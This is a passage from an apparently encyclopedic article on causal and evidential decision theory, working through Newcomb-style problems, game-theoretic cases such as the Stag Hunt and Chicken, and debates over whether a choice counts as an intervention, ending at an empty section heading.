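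If Lewis is right, a modeller can rename O as F and keep everything else. The worked Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes a Newcomb problem with 1 in the transparent box and 2 in the opaque one. Some Prisoner's Dilemmas have payoffs that no fixed amount in the transparent box can reproduce. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) defends Lewis and treats only the ranking of the four outcomes as essential.

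Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. His counterexamples, which Badici sets out, are games in which a player is nearly certain that both players will act alike, but for unrelated reasons. For instance, suppose the player is 99% sure of defecting and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that the opponent will defect. Their choices match with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98. But the probability that the opponent cooperates is still 0.01 if the player cooperates, so EDT, like CDT, recommends defecting.

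Badici accepts cases like this but denies that they refute Lewis. He reads Lewis as requiring a good replica to reason like the agent, not merely to be likely to do the same thing. Lewis's measure of reliability supports this reading. The opponent matches the agent with probability 0.01 if the agent cooperates and 0.99 if the agent defects, so the average is 0.5, the same as for the lazy predictor. Lewis was also willing to count a case that met his conditions as a version of Newcomb's problem even if CDT and EDT agreed about it.

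José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem only if the players are highly confident that they are alike. He argued that such confident players cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently, so they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required high confidence. The worked example from the last section supports his reply. The players act differently in 180 of 1,000 games, so those outcomes are not negligible, and CDT and EDT still disagree. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also rejects Bermúdez's argument.

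Bermúdez later argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strategic problem, in which what is rational for each player depends partly on what is rational for the other. He thinks Newcomb's predictor has no preferences over the outcomes and doesn't really choose. Badici answers that the predictor could have predicted something else and prefers to be right.

This reply seems weaker. A predictor that cares only about being right is equally satisfied with correctly predicting one-boxing or two-boxing, while both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Sobel therefore counts Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma between chooser and predictor only in versions where both would prefer the one-boxing outcome. But Lewis compares the box-chooser with a single prisoner, and for that comparison the other party's preferences matter only because they affect the probability of what that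 party does.

Others have used the equivalence to apply results from one problem to the other. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses game theory to argue that an agent should two-box if the problem occurs once but one-box if it repeats indefinitely. The reason may be that cooperating now can bring about later cooperation if the other party responds to earlier rounds, which a causal graph represents with arrows from the agent's current act to the other party's later acts.

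### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch a stag only together, in which case each gets 3. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 whatever the other does.

The graph is again A ← T → O and A → U ← O, with no arrow between the acts. Neither act dominates, because hunting stag is better if the other hunter does so and worse if not. Let p be the probability that the other hunts stag. An intervention on A leaves it unchanged, so the CDT values are

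Stag: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Hare: 2

CDT recommends the stag if p is more than 2/3. EDT applies the same threshold to P(O = stag | A = stag), the probability that the other player hunts stag given that the agent does.

Suppose the hunters are correlated in the same way as the players in the worked Prisoner's Dilemma, with hunting stag in place of cooperating. Then p is 0.5, so CDT values the stag at 1.5 and recommends the hare. But P(O = stag | A = stag) is 0.82, so EDT values the stag at 2.46 and recommends it.

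CDT and EDT disagree about a Stag Hunt between correlated players only when 2/3 lies between p and the conditional probability. If T is cooperative with probability 0.9, p rises to 0.82 and the conditional probability to 0.89, so both theories recommend the stag. If T is cooperative with probability 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.18 and 0.5, so both recommend the hare.

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, errors in p can change CDT's recommendation here. Suppose the agent estimates p for a CDT calculation from records of 1,000 earlier hunts. The right estimate is the share of all partners who hunted stag, which is 0.5 in the example. Using only the hunts in which the first hunter chose stag gives 0.82, which leads to the wrong recommendation by CDT's standards.

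Learning T also becomes worthwhile. An agent who learns that T is cooperative has p = 0.9 and should hunt stag, for an expected 2.7. If T is uncooperative, the agent should hunt hare and get 2. Knowing T before choosing therefore raises the expected value from 2 to 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.35. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same information would be worth nothing to an agent who follows CDT, because the agent would defect either way.

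In the Stag Hunt, two hunters will both hunt stag if each expects the other to, and the same is true of hare. CDT can recommend either choice, depending on the probability p that the agent assigns to the other hunting stag, but the payoffs alone do not determine what p should be.

### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs are the same as in the worked Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the two worst outcomes are swapped. Each driver gets 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0.

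The graph is unchanged. With p as the probability that the other driver swerves, the CDT values are

Swerve: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Go straight: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

In Chicken, CDT recommends going straight if p, the probability that the other driver swerves, is more than 1/2, because going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves. Confidence that the other player will cooperate is therefore a reason not to cooperate, unlike in the Stag Hunt, where it is a reason to cooperate.

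T is the same as in the worked example, except that "cooperative" now means cautious. Since p is exactly 0.5, CDT values both acts at 1.5 and is indifferent. EDT recommends swerving, because going straight is evidence that the other driver will go straight too. It values swerving at 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 = 1.82 and going straight at 0.18 × 3 = 0.54.

If T is cautious with probability 0.7, p, the agent's probability that the other driver will swerve, rises to 0.66. CDT now recommends going straight, with an expected payoff of 1.98, compared with 1.66 for swerving. EDT still recommends swerving, with an expected payoff of about 1.86, compared with about 0.79 for going straight, because an agent who goes straight is still probably in a reckless pair.

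The number 0.66 describes the other driver before the agent reasons about the game. If the agent thinks that the other driver is making the same calculation and will also go straight, p falls and swerving becomes better. The formula gives an answer for each p but does not determine when the agent should stop revising p. This problem is more severe in Death in Damascus.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma played in turn

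Now let the agent in the worked Prisoner's Dilemma move first. The opponent sees the move and copies it with probability 0.9, doing the opposite otherwise. The graph is

A → O

A → U ← O

The agent's act now has a causal path to the opponent's act, so P(O = C | do(A = C)) is 0.9 and P(O = C | do(A = D)) is 0.1. The CDT values are

Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defect: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

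CDT recommends cooperating. The payoff table is unchanged, so defecting is still better for each fixed act by the opponent. But the opponent's act is no longer fixed, so the dominance argument fails, as it did for the student deciding whether to study.

EDT gives the same values, because no common cause links the two acts. It also gives these values when the players move separately and match 90% of the time. A modeller cannot work out which situation produced a record from how often the players match, and has to know whether the opponent saw the move.

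In some games, one player's choice influences the other's, and the two choices also share a common cause. Suppose the second player copies the first with probability k and otherwise follows T, as in the worked example. Cooperating then raises the probability that the opponent cooperates by k, which adds 2k to the agent's expected payoff, while defecting directly adds 1. So CDT recommends cooperating only if k is above 1/2.

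At k = 0.4, the expected value under CDT is 1.4 for cooperating and 1.6 for defecting, so it recommends defecting. EDT also includes the evidence that the agent's choice gives about T. This raises the probability that the opponent cooperates to about 0.89 if the agent cooperates and lowers it to about 0.11 if the agent defects. The expected values are then about 1.78 for cooperating and 1.22 for defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating. As in the version of the smoking lesion problem where smoking causes some cancer, the observed correlation is larger than the causal effect that CDT uses.

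After seeing the first move, the second player still gains 1 by defecting, so CDT and EDT both recommend defecting at that point, just as they both recommend two-boxing when the agent can see what is in each of Newcomb's boxes. A probability of 0.9 might therefore describe someone who values reciprocity or has promised to reciprocate, but not someone who is maximising the listed payoffs. If the first player expects the second to maximise those payoffs, and so to defect whatever the first player does, CDT recommends that the first player defect too.

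### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised Evidential Blackmail as a case in which following EDT is expensive. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and can predict perfectly, from the agent's source code, whether it would pay if asked. The researcher asks for $100 million in either of two situations:

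- there is no scandal and the agent would pay
- there is a scandal and the agent would refuse

The message explains this arrangement but not which situation holds. With S for the scandal, R for the message, A for paying or refusing, and T for the agent's disposition to pay or refuse when asked, the graph is

S → R ← T → A

S → U ← A

Soares and Fallenstein's graph has no separate node for T, but adding one shows where the correlation comes from. Before the message arrives, the scandal and the disposition are independent. The message depends on both, so it is a common effect, or collider, and learning that it has arrived makes them correlated. An agent disposed to pay can then infer that there is no scandal, and one disposed to refuse can infer that there is one.

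The agent has already seen the message, so both theories take it as given. EDT recommends paying, because paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal and the agent loses only the $100 million, whereas refusing is conclusive evidence of a scandal and the agent loses $150 million.

For CDT, delete the arrow from T to A. The act is then no evidence about the disposition or, through it, about the scandal. Let s be the probability of a scandal given the message. In millions of dollars, the expected losses are

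Pay: 100 + 150s

Refuse: 150s

Refusing is better by 100 for every s. An agent that thought both dispositions equally likely would have s = 0.004 and expect to lose 0.6 by refusing. An agent certain of its own disposition to refuse would have s = 1 and expect to lose 150 by refusing or 250 by paying.

The researcher's behaviour makes the difference larger over many cases. An agent disposed to pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses an average of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2. An agent disposed to refuse receives it only when there is a scandal, and loses an average of 0.004 × 150 = 0.6. Agents who follow EDT end up much poorer here than agents who follow CDT, although they usually end up richer in Newcomb's problem.

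The table compares the five cases. The Stag Hunt and Chicken rows use the worked example's probabilities for T, and the sequential row uses the opponent who copies with probability 0.9.

| Case | What the act can influence | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Only the agent's own payoff | Two-box, better by 1,000 for every m | One-box, 990,000 against 11,000 |
| Stag Hunt | Only the payoffs, not the other hunter's choice | Hare, 2 against 1.5; stag if p is above 2/3 | Stag, 2.46 against 2 |
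| Chicken | Only the payoffs, not the other driver's choice | Indifferent, 1.5 each; straight if p is above 1/2 | Swerve, 1.82 against 0.54 |
| Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma | The opponent's act and the payoffs | Cooperate, 1.8 against 1.2 | Cooperate, 1.8 against 1.2 |
| Evidential Blackmail | The payment, not the scandal | Refuse, better by $100 million for every s | Pay, a loss of $100 million against $150 million |

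## Whether a choice counts as an intervention

The CDT calculations so far have deleted the arrows into the act and set its value directly. An experimenter does something similar when assigning subjects to groups at random. It is less clear that an agent does this by choosing, because a choice comes from the agent's upbringing, beliefs and habits, and some of these may be variables in the graph.

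### One formula for both theories

Glymour and Meek argued that CDT and EDT use the same formula for expected utility, with ordinary conditional probabilities, but condition on different events. An evidential decision theorist conditions on an event E, such as smoking. A causal decision theorist conditions on an action I that brings E about. If that action comes from outside the system, it carries no information about the gene. The dispute is then over the factual question of whether choosing is an intervention. Glymour and Meek thought the agent should examine the causal facts in each case and condition on whichever event fits them, rather than always siding with one theory.

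Judea Pearl took a firmer view, arguing that it is common sense to treat every real decision as an intervention, and he defined expected utility with P(outcome | do(act)). *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) returns to Glymour and Meek's proposal and extends it to "exotic" cases, such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers. Hitchcock considers only agents who are fully confident in one causal model, and notes that the case of several models is much more complex.

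### An added variable or an operator

Glymour and Meek's kind of intervention can be drawn in the graph. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, add a variable I with an arrow into the act:

I → A ← T → O

The variable I can make the agent cooperate, make the agent defect, or leave the agent alone, in which case T influences A as before. Nothing in the model influences I. The only path from I to O passes through A, where two arrows meet, so the causal Markov condition makes I independent of T and O. The opponent therefore cooperates with probability 0.5 whether I forces the agent to cooperate or defect, the same as P(O = C | do(A = a)).

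Pearl's operator needs no extra variable because it is an instruction to rewrite the model. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that P(y | do(x)) looks like a conditional probability but isn't one. He finds a related problem in Glymour and Meek's version. They take the model's ordinary probabilities to be the ones that hold when I is set to no intervention, so the other values of I have probability zero, and conditioning on them means dividing by zero. An agent who supposes them anyway is considering a hypothetical act, which is closer to CDT's subjunctive supposition than to EDT. The two theories can truly share a formula only if interventions have positive probabilities.

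Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, defends the shared formula in another way. Someone who learns that X has been made true learns more than that X is true, and should condition on that as well. In a causal graph, this amounts to averaging over the values of the act's parents:

P(o | do(A = a)) = Σ P(o | A = a, parents of A) × P(parents of A)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is the only parent. For defection, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. EDT weights the same conditional probabilities by the probability of each value of T given defection, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Huber concludes that this version of CDT is a form of EDT that uses all the agent's evidence. This conclusion holds only if that evidence includes the fact that the agent brought about the act unaided, which critics of the approach doubt.

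### Choices that leave no room for an intervention

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three objections to treating choices as interventions. One is that a suitable intervention may not exist. In a structural model, intervening on a variable requires a background factor, the u in its equation. Schwarz describes a Newcomb problem in which the agent's disposition fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs only because its evidence about the disposition is imperfect. The choice then has no background factor, so nothing could make it vary independently of the disposition.

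The earlier Newcomb problem was of this kind. Its agents always acted on their predispositions, and only the predictor made errors. The calculation still gave an answer because Pearl's operator can delete any equation. But no event in the model corresponded to the deletion, so there was no intervention to condition on.

One reply is that an agent whose act is fully determined has no real choice. Schwarz answers that determined agents, such as robots, still face decisions. Many people study decision theory to program robots, and a theory that required an undetermined will would not apply to them.

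Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, agrees that some agents should not see themselves as intervening. Suppose a predictor is right in every possible case, not just every case so far. If the agent could set the act independently of the factors the predictor relies on, the prediction would be wrong in some possible cases, so the agent should not see the act as an intervention. The same conclusion holds if the predictor is right 95% of the time and the remaining 5% is pure chance, with no hidden cause for the agent to exploit. Stern thinks that EDT gives the right advice in both cases. With the 95% predictor, the expected value under EDT is $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing.

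Stern also thinks these agents have a decision to make. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, he argues that an agent has one if it doesn't yet know which act it will perform and will do whatever it decides.

### Interventions the agent does not control

Even if the act has a background factor, the agent may have no control over that factor. Schwarz imagines that one-boxing can result either from the agent's disposition or from random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles. The fluctuations are independent of the disposition, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention. But conditioning on them only shows what would be likely if the agent's arm twitched towards one box. The fluctuations don't depend on what the agent believes or wants, so they are a poor guide to what the agent should decide.

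The worked Prisoner's Dilemma has the same gap. Each player follows T with probability 0.9, and the model doesn't specify why players deviate in the other 10% of cases. If they reason their way to a different act, their reasoning might count as an intervention, but a slip of the hand does not. Stern gives the example of a predictor who fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. This predictor's errors have a cause outside the graph, but the agent can't use that cause.

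An intervention must also affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. This may fail for Soares and Fallenstein's overheating agent, whose act is not really a single node. Suppose that in the worked Prisoner's Dilemma it defects only after a long calculation that overheats it, at a cost of 1.5, and cooperates without calculating. The calculation influences both A and U. Setting A by force leaves the probability of a long calculation unchanged, so both acts have the same expected heat cost, and CDT still favours defecting by 1. But an agent that decides to defect can expect 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, compared with 1 if it decides to cooperate. The formula evaluates only the final movement, although the agent is choosing the whole process that leads to it. The problem is more serious for exact copies, because the same process produces both players' acts.

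### Uncertainty between causal models

Schwarz takes his remaining objection from Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017). The objection applies even when every model the agent considers has a proper intervention variable.

Suppose an agent is sure that an intervention I has no influence on an outcome O and shares no cause with it, but is unsure of the probabilities. Two models are equally credible. In H₁, I = 1 and O = 1 each have probability 0.9. In H₂, each has probability 0.1. I and O are independent within each model. Writing Cr for the agent's degrees of belief, Cr(O = 1) is 0.5 at first. The agent then learns that I = 1:

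Cr(I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Cr(H₁ | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

Cr(O = 1 | I = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Learning I raises the probability of O from 0.5 to 0.82, although I and O are unconnected in both models. This happens because the intervention is evidence about which model is true, and the probability of O depends on which model is true.

The worked Prisoner's Dilemma also gave 0.82, and the arithmetic here is the same except that the unknown model replaces T. Let I = 1 mean that the agent intervenes to cooperate, I = 0 that the agent intervenes to defect, and O = 1 that the opponent cooperates. An agent who conditions on its own interventions values cooperating at 1.64 and defecting at 1.36. EDT assigns the same values, so conditioning on interventions has not produced a causal decision theory.

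Stern gives an example in which such beliefs are reasonable. Two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, which are causally unconnected. One gives each event a chance of 0.8, the other gives each 0.4, and you trust them equally. You then see rain in New Orleans. Your trust in the first meteorologist should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67. Stern concludes that the causal Markov condition applies to the objective probabilities in a model but not to the beliefs of someone who is unsure which model is true.

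Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu seem to prefer that the agent keep the two distributions separate rather than average them. Stern replies that an agent with definite degrees of belief about the models should average them, just as someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed should give heads a probability of 0.75.

His repair in the 2017 paper is to calculate expected utility within each model first and only then average over the models. In Schwarz's notation, with K for a causal model, the rule is

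EU(a) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(o | do(A = a), K) × U(a, o)]

where the outer sum runs over models and the inner one over outcomes. In the example, cooperating is worth 1.8 under H₁ and 0.2 under H₂, while defecting is worth 2.8 and 1.2. Each model has a weight of 0.5, so cooperating gets 1 and defecting gets 2. The weights are the same for both acts, so it no longer matters what an act suggests about which model is true.

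This is Lewis's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Lewis's own hypotheses are complete, and James Joyce objected that nobody can have beliefs about anything so detailed. Stern's models need only the variables the agent considers relevant and their common causes. An agent considering two graphs, each with two possible sets of probabilities, has four hypotheses to weigh. One drawback, Huber points out, is that the recommendation can depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, as it did for the student who divided them into passing and failing.

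### Is do() still needed?

Schwarz notes that Stern's formula removes spurious correlations twice, once by averaging over models with fixed weights and once by using do(). He argues that the averaging is enough. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so the agent can consider two models with the same graph, one in which the box has probability 1 of being full and one in which it has probability 1 of being empty. Within each model, ordinary conditioning on the act favours two-boxing by 1,000, so the average does too.

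The calculation uses no interventions, so it doesn't matter whether they exist or whether the agent controls them. The result is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms. Schwarz still finds causal models useful as dependency hypotheses, but he considers the idea of an intervention redundant.

Schwarz's method works only if the models are detailed enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T could be cooperative in one model and uncooperative in another. Conditioning on the act within each model and averaging gives 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. But if the agent uses a single model in which T is cooperative with probability 0.5, conditioning gives 1.64 and 1.36, and only do() gives the causal values. The operator therefore lets a modeller leave a common cause uncertain within a model. Without it, each model must fix the value of every common cause of the act and the outcome, or of something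 else that screens one off from the other. Schwarz accepts that such detailed models may not suit someone who interprets the probabilities as population frequencies.

Vassend argues that conditional probabilities can't replace causal models, even in ordinary cases that don't resemble Newcomb's problem. In his examples, the best act is clearly one that has no influence on the desired outcome. He argues that under EDT, an act that the agent thinks has no influence on the outcome is never the best one.

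In terms of conditional probabilities, an act is neutral if conditioning on it leaves the overall probability of an outcome unchanged. When only two acts are possible, one cannot be neutral while the other is harmful, because the overall probability is an average over both. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.9 if left alone and 0.5 if given a certain drug, and the doctor thinks she is equally likely to do either. Her overall probability of recovery is 0.7, and leaving the patient alone raises it to 0.9, so doing nothing appears to promote recovery. A causal model can instead compare each act with what happens when nobody intervenes, and so represent the drug as harmful and doing nothing as neutral.

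EDT still recommends leaving this patient alone, since 0.9 is more than 0.5, but Vassend objects to the reasoning. He thinks a complete theory should capture why an act is best, and that people often have no precise probabilities and have to decide by causal inference. He also argues that the difference between the theories disappears if their probabilities can be obtained in any way. This is a good argument for using causal models, but it has less force against Schwarz, who also uses them and objects only to interventions.

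### Restricting what counts as a choice

Interventionists can also answer that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. A Newcomb agent may have good reason to think it is not intervening. On this view, it then has good reason to think it is not really choosing, but it should plan only for the possibility that it is choosing.

The definition doesn't by itself solve the problem of uncertainty between models, and in *The Chances of Choices* Stern looks for a further condition that would. He shows that the unwanted correlation disappears if the intervention has the same probability in every model. In the example with H₁ and H₂, if I = 1 has probability 0.5 in both models, learning I gives no evidence about which model is true, so the probability of O stays at 0.5.

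Stern considers two conditions, either of which would guarantee this. The first is that a choice is genuine only if all the options have equal chances beforehand, so that nothing has inclined the agent towards any of them. The second, which is weaker, is that the agent must be certain of the chance of each option, whatever it is. Either would allow an agent to follow CDT's recommendations while using EDT's formula, at least if it has no advance evidence about the effects of its act. Stern took up the case where it does have such evidence in a 2021 paper.

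Stern finds the equal-chances condition attractive because it solves several problems at once, but he leaves open whether it is true. The condition is very demanding, because upbringing and personality make most people more likely to choose some options than others. Under this condition, a lifelong smoker deciding whether to have another cigarette would not be making a genuine choice.

### Agents who are unsure whether they are intervening

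An agent that doesn't know whether its choice is an intervention might average the values that the two theories give. Let c be its confidence that it is intervening. In the worked Prisoner's Dilemma, the values would be

Cooperate: c × 1 + (1 − c) × 1.64

Defect: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 1.36

Defecting is better if c is above about 0.22. In Newcomb's problem with a 95% predictor, Stern calculates that two-boxing is better only if c is above 899/900, because much more money depends on the correlation.

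He rejects this simple average because an act can be correlated with many things, and the agent may know that some of those correlations don't apply to its own choice. His example is Moriah, who is thinking of dyeing her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, while an obsession with Halloween causes children to have yellow skin and to be ostracised at school. Moriah suspects that this obsession may be influencing her decision, but she is sure that her iron levels are not. The simple average would treat the correlation with fatigue as a reason not to dye her skin unless she was certain that she was intervening.

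Stern therefore conditions on the intention to act instead of the act, separately within each causal model the agent considers possible. Moriah's intention may be evidence that she will be ostracised, but not evidence of fatigue. In the smoking lesion, an agent has some reason to abstain if it suspects that the gene has influenced its intention to smoke. Stern admits that most philosophers would disagree.

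Whether a choice is an intervention also depends on which variables are in the graph. Moriah's choice is an intervention in a graph that contains only iron deficiency, skin colour and fatigue, but may not be one if the graph includes her obsession. In a complete graph of a deterministic universe, no choice would be an intervention.

### Bets on the past and the laws of nature

Arif Ahmed devised cases in which determinism causes trouble for CDT. Kment gives versions of two of them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. In the first, an agent is certain that determinism is true and can choose whether to raise its arm. Its payoff depends on whether P is true, where P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature guarantee that it will not raise its arm.

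| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

The agent can't influence yesterday or the laws, so CDT holds the probability of P fixed at some value q. Raising the arm is then worth 11q − 1 dollars and not raising it is worth 11q − 10, so CDT recommends raising it, by a margin of $9. But P is true exactly when the agent doesn't raise its arm, so the agent is certain to lose $1 if it raises its arm and certain to win $1 if it doesn't. EDT recommends not raising it, and Ahmed and Kment agree.

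In a causal graph, P is upstream of the act and fully determines it. The CDT calculation gives weight to the $10 outcome, which the agent knows is impossible because it would raise its arm although the past and the laws guarantee that it won't. Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor has no such impossible outcome, so someone who favours two-boxing there can still refuse to raise an arm here.

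In the second case, the agent is confident of L, a deterministic law, and has to assert either L or its negation. It gets 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The obvious choice is to assert L. But many versions of CDT evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent chose it while the past stayed the same. Suppose L would be true if the agent asserted it. In the nearest possibility where the agent asserts the negation instead, the past is the same but the act is different. L doesn't allow that combination, so L is false there and the negation is true. By this standard, asserting the negation is always at least as good as asserting L, however confident the agent is of L.

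A causal graph can avoid this second result by making L a variable that the act doesn't influence, so that L's probability stays high under do(). Treating P the same way gives the wrong answer in the first bet. Some philosophers instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly, which gives the right answer in both bets. But Kment constructs a third bet on which that approach fails.

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against a related dilemma about determinism posed by Adam Elga. Fusco treats the laws as predictors and relies on the fact that an act's value under CDT can change with the agent's beliefs about what they will do.

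### Kment's mixed rule

Kment proposes that an agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision doesn't affect, including the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with those facts. From this he derives a mixture of the two theories. Let w be the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does a, given that they are compatible with a. Then

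U(a) = w × (EDT's value for a if they settle it) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for a if they don't)

In the arm-raising case, w is 1 and the agent should follow EDT. In Newcomb's problem, an agent should one-box if it is certain that the past and the laws settle its choice, and two-box if it is certain that they don't. The predictor's accuracy doesn't by itself determine what the agent should do. Kment therefore has to give up the general principle behind the dominance argument for two-boxing.

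If an agent is unsure whether its choice is settled, which option is better depends on the stakes. Suppose that EDT's earlier figures hold if the choice is settled and CDT's hold if it isn't, and that a settled choice is equally likely to go either way. In the worked Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is better only if w is above about 0.78, which requires the agent to be about 88% confident beforehand that its choice is settled. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better if the agent is only about 0.2% confident.

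The rule doesn't always agree with one theory or the other. Kment describes a version of the bet on L with three possibilities:

- With probability 0.6, L is true and the facts guarantee that the agent will deny it.
- With probability 0.1, L is true and the facts guarantee that the agent will assert it.
- With probability 0.3, L is false and the agent could do either.

To evaluate asserting L, the agent ignores the first possibility, in which it cannot assert L. The probability of L is then 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. To evaluate denying L, the agent ignores the second possibility, and the probability that the denial is true is then 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. So the agent should deny L, although it is 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because most of that confidence comes from a possibility in which the agent could not have asserted L.

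## When the agent's own inclination carries information

P(outcome | do(act)) averages over everyone, whatever each person was inclined to do. This causes no trouble in the smoking lesion, because CDT favours smoking whether or not the agent has the gene. But when the best act depends on a hidden circumstance that also shapes the agent's inclination, the average leaves out information the agent could use, even if nobody has predicted or copied the agent.

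### The paradox of inevitable regret

Pearl (2010), in *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret*, imagines a study of two schools. Researchers randomly assign 200 students, 100 to each school, and half the students at each school fail the final exam. Another 200 students choose for themselves, 100 for each school, and all of them fail. One possible explanation is that the exam covers maths and history, but school A neglects maths and school B neglects history. Students who choose freely would then pick the school that suits their strengths and never work on their weak subject.

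The interventional probability of passing is 0.5 for both schools, so CDT seems to be indifferent. But suppose Joe is about to choose A. Half the students whom the researchers assigned to B would have chosen B anyway, and the free-choice group shows that such students fail. The other half would have chosen A. In symbols,

P(pass | do(B)) = 0.5 × P(pass | do(B), inclined to A) + 0.5 × P(pass | do(B), inclined to B)

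0.5 = 0.5 × P(pass | do(B), inclined to A) + 0.5 × 0

So a student inclined to A who goes to B passes with probability 1. Joe would fail at A and pass at B.

This is the effect of treatment on the treated, the average difference a treatment makes to the people who would take it of their own accord. For students who choose A, going to A instead of B lowers the probability of passing from 1 to 0, although it makes no difference on average across all students. With only two options, a randomised trial and a record of free choices are together enough to calculate this effect, whatever produced the choices. Joe can use the result because he knows his inclination before he enrols, whereas the person who called heads and lost learned the relevant fact only after the coin flip.

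The paradox arises when the students read the study. Joe was inclined to choose A, so he decides on B. But that seems to make him a student who chooses B, and those students would do better at A. He expects to regret either choice, so he might as well flip a coin.

Pearl replies that a student who accepts the study and reasons from it no longer resembles the students in it, who didn't know how misleading their own judgement was. The study therefore doesn't predict what will happen to him. If Joe dismisses the study because he thinks he is special, he does resemble those students, and he will fail whichever school he chooses. But then only an outside observer foresees the failure, and Joe has no dilemma. Pearl advises Joe to switch to B if he was about to choose A. It is unknown whether he should switch again after noticing that every choice looks futile, because noticing this may make him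 unlike the students in the study.

A modeller can represent Pearl's advice by adding a variable I for the inclination Joe had before he read the study:

strengths → I → choice → exam

strengths → exam

When conditioned on I = A, the CDT formula gives a probability of 1 for passing at B and 0 for passing at A. The formula already allowed for observations, so the mistake was to leave out the observation that I = A.

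### The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma

*Counterfactual Rationality* (Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, 2025) applies the same idea to games. In its Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner's circumstances are either favourable or adverse, depending on factors such as the temper of the police, the quality of the defence lawyer and the mood of the jury. Each prisoner's circumstances are adverse with probability 0.6, independently of the other's. The prisoners can't observe these circumstances, which affect both the payoffs and what each prisoner is inclined to do.

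| Circumstances of first and second prisoner | Both cooperate | Only first defects | Only second defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse, adverse (0.36) | −1.5, −1.5 | 0, −14 | −14, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Adverse, favourable (0.24) | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −8, 0 | 0, −8 |
| Favourable, adverse (0.24) | −1, −1 | 0, −8 | 0, 0 | −8, 0 |
| Favourable, favourable (0.16) | 0, 0 | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Average | −1.02, −1.02 | −0.48, −6.96 | −6.96, −0.48 | −1.92, −1.92 |

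The bottom row gives the interventional payoffs, which are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting dominates, so each prisoner gets about −1.9, although each would get about −1 if both cooperated.

The instinct of prisoner i follows the rule

Xᵢ := Rᵢ ⊕ Uᵢ

where Uᵢ is 1 if the circumstances are favourable, Rᵢ is 1 if the prisoner reads them correctly, and ⊕ gives 0 if the two values are equal and 1 if they differ. An Xᵢ of 0 means cooperating and 1 means defecting. A prisoner who reads the situation correctly therefore feels like cooperating in favourable circumstances and defecting in adverse ones. A prisoner who misreads it feels like doing the opposite.

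Suppose first that both prisoners read their situations correctly. If they follow their instincts, both defect in the top row of the table, only the first prisoner defects in the next row, only the second prisoner defects in the row after that, and neither defects in the last. The cells for these four outcomes all contain 0, 0, so following instinct gives each prisoner 0.

Now suppose both misread their situations. If they follow their instincts, each gets −1.5 × 0.36 − 8 × 0.24 = −2.46 (Maiti and colleagues give about −2.4), which is worse than mutual defection. The interventional payoffs are the same in both scenarios, because do() replaces the rule for Xᵢ and the scenarios differ only in that rule. An experimenter who assigned acts at random and recorded only the acts and payoffs could not tell the scenarios apart.

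### Following, overriding and using an instinct

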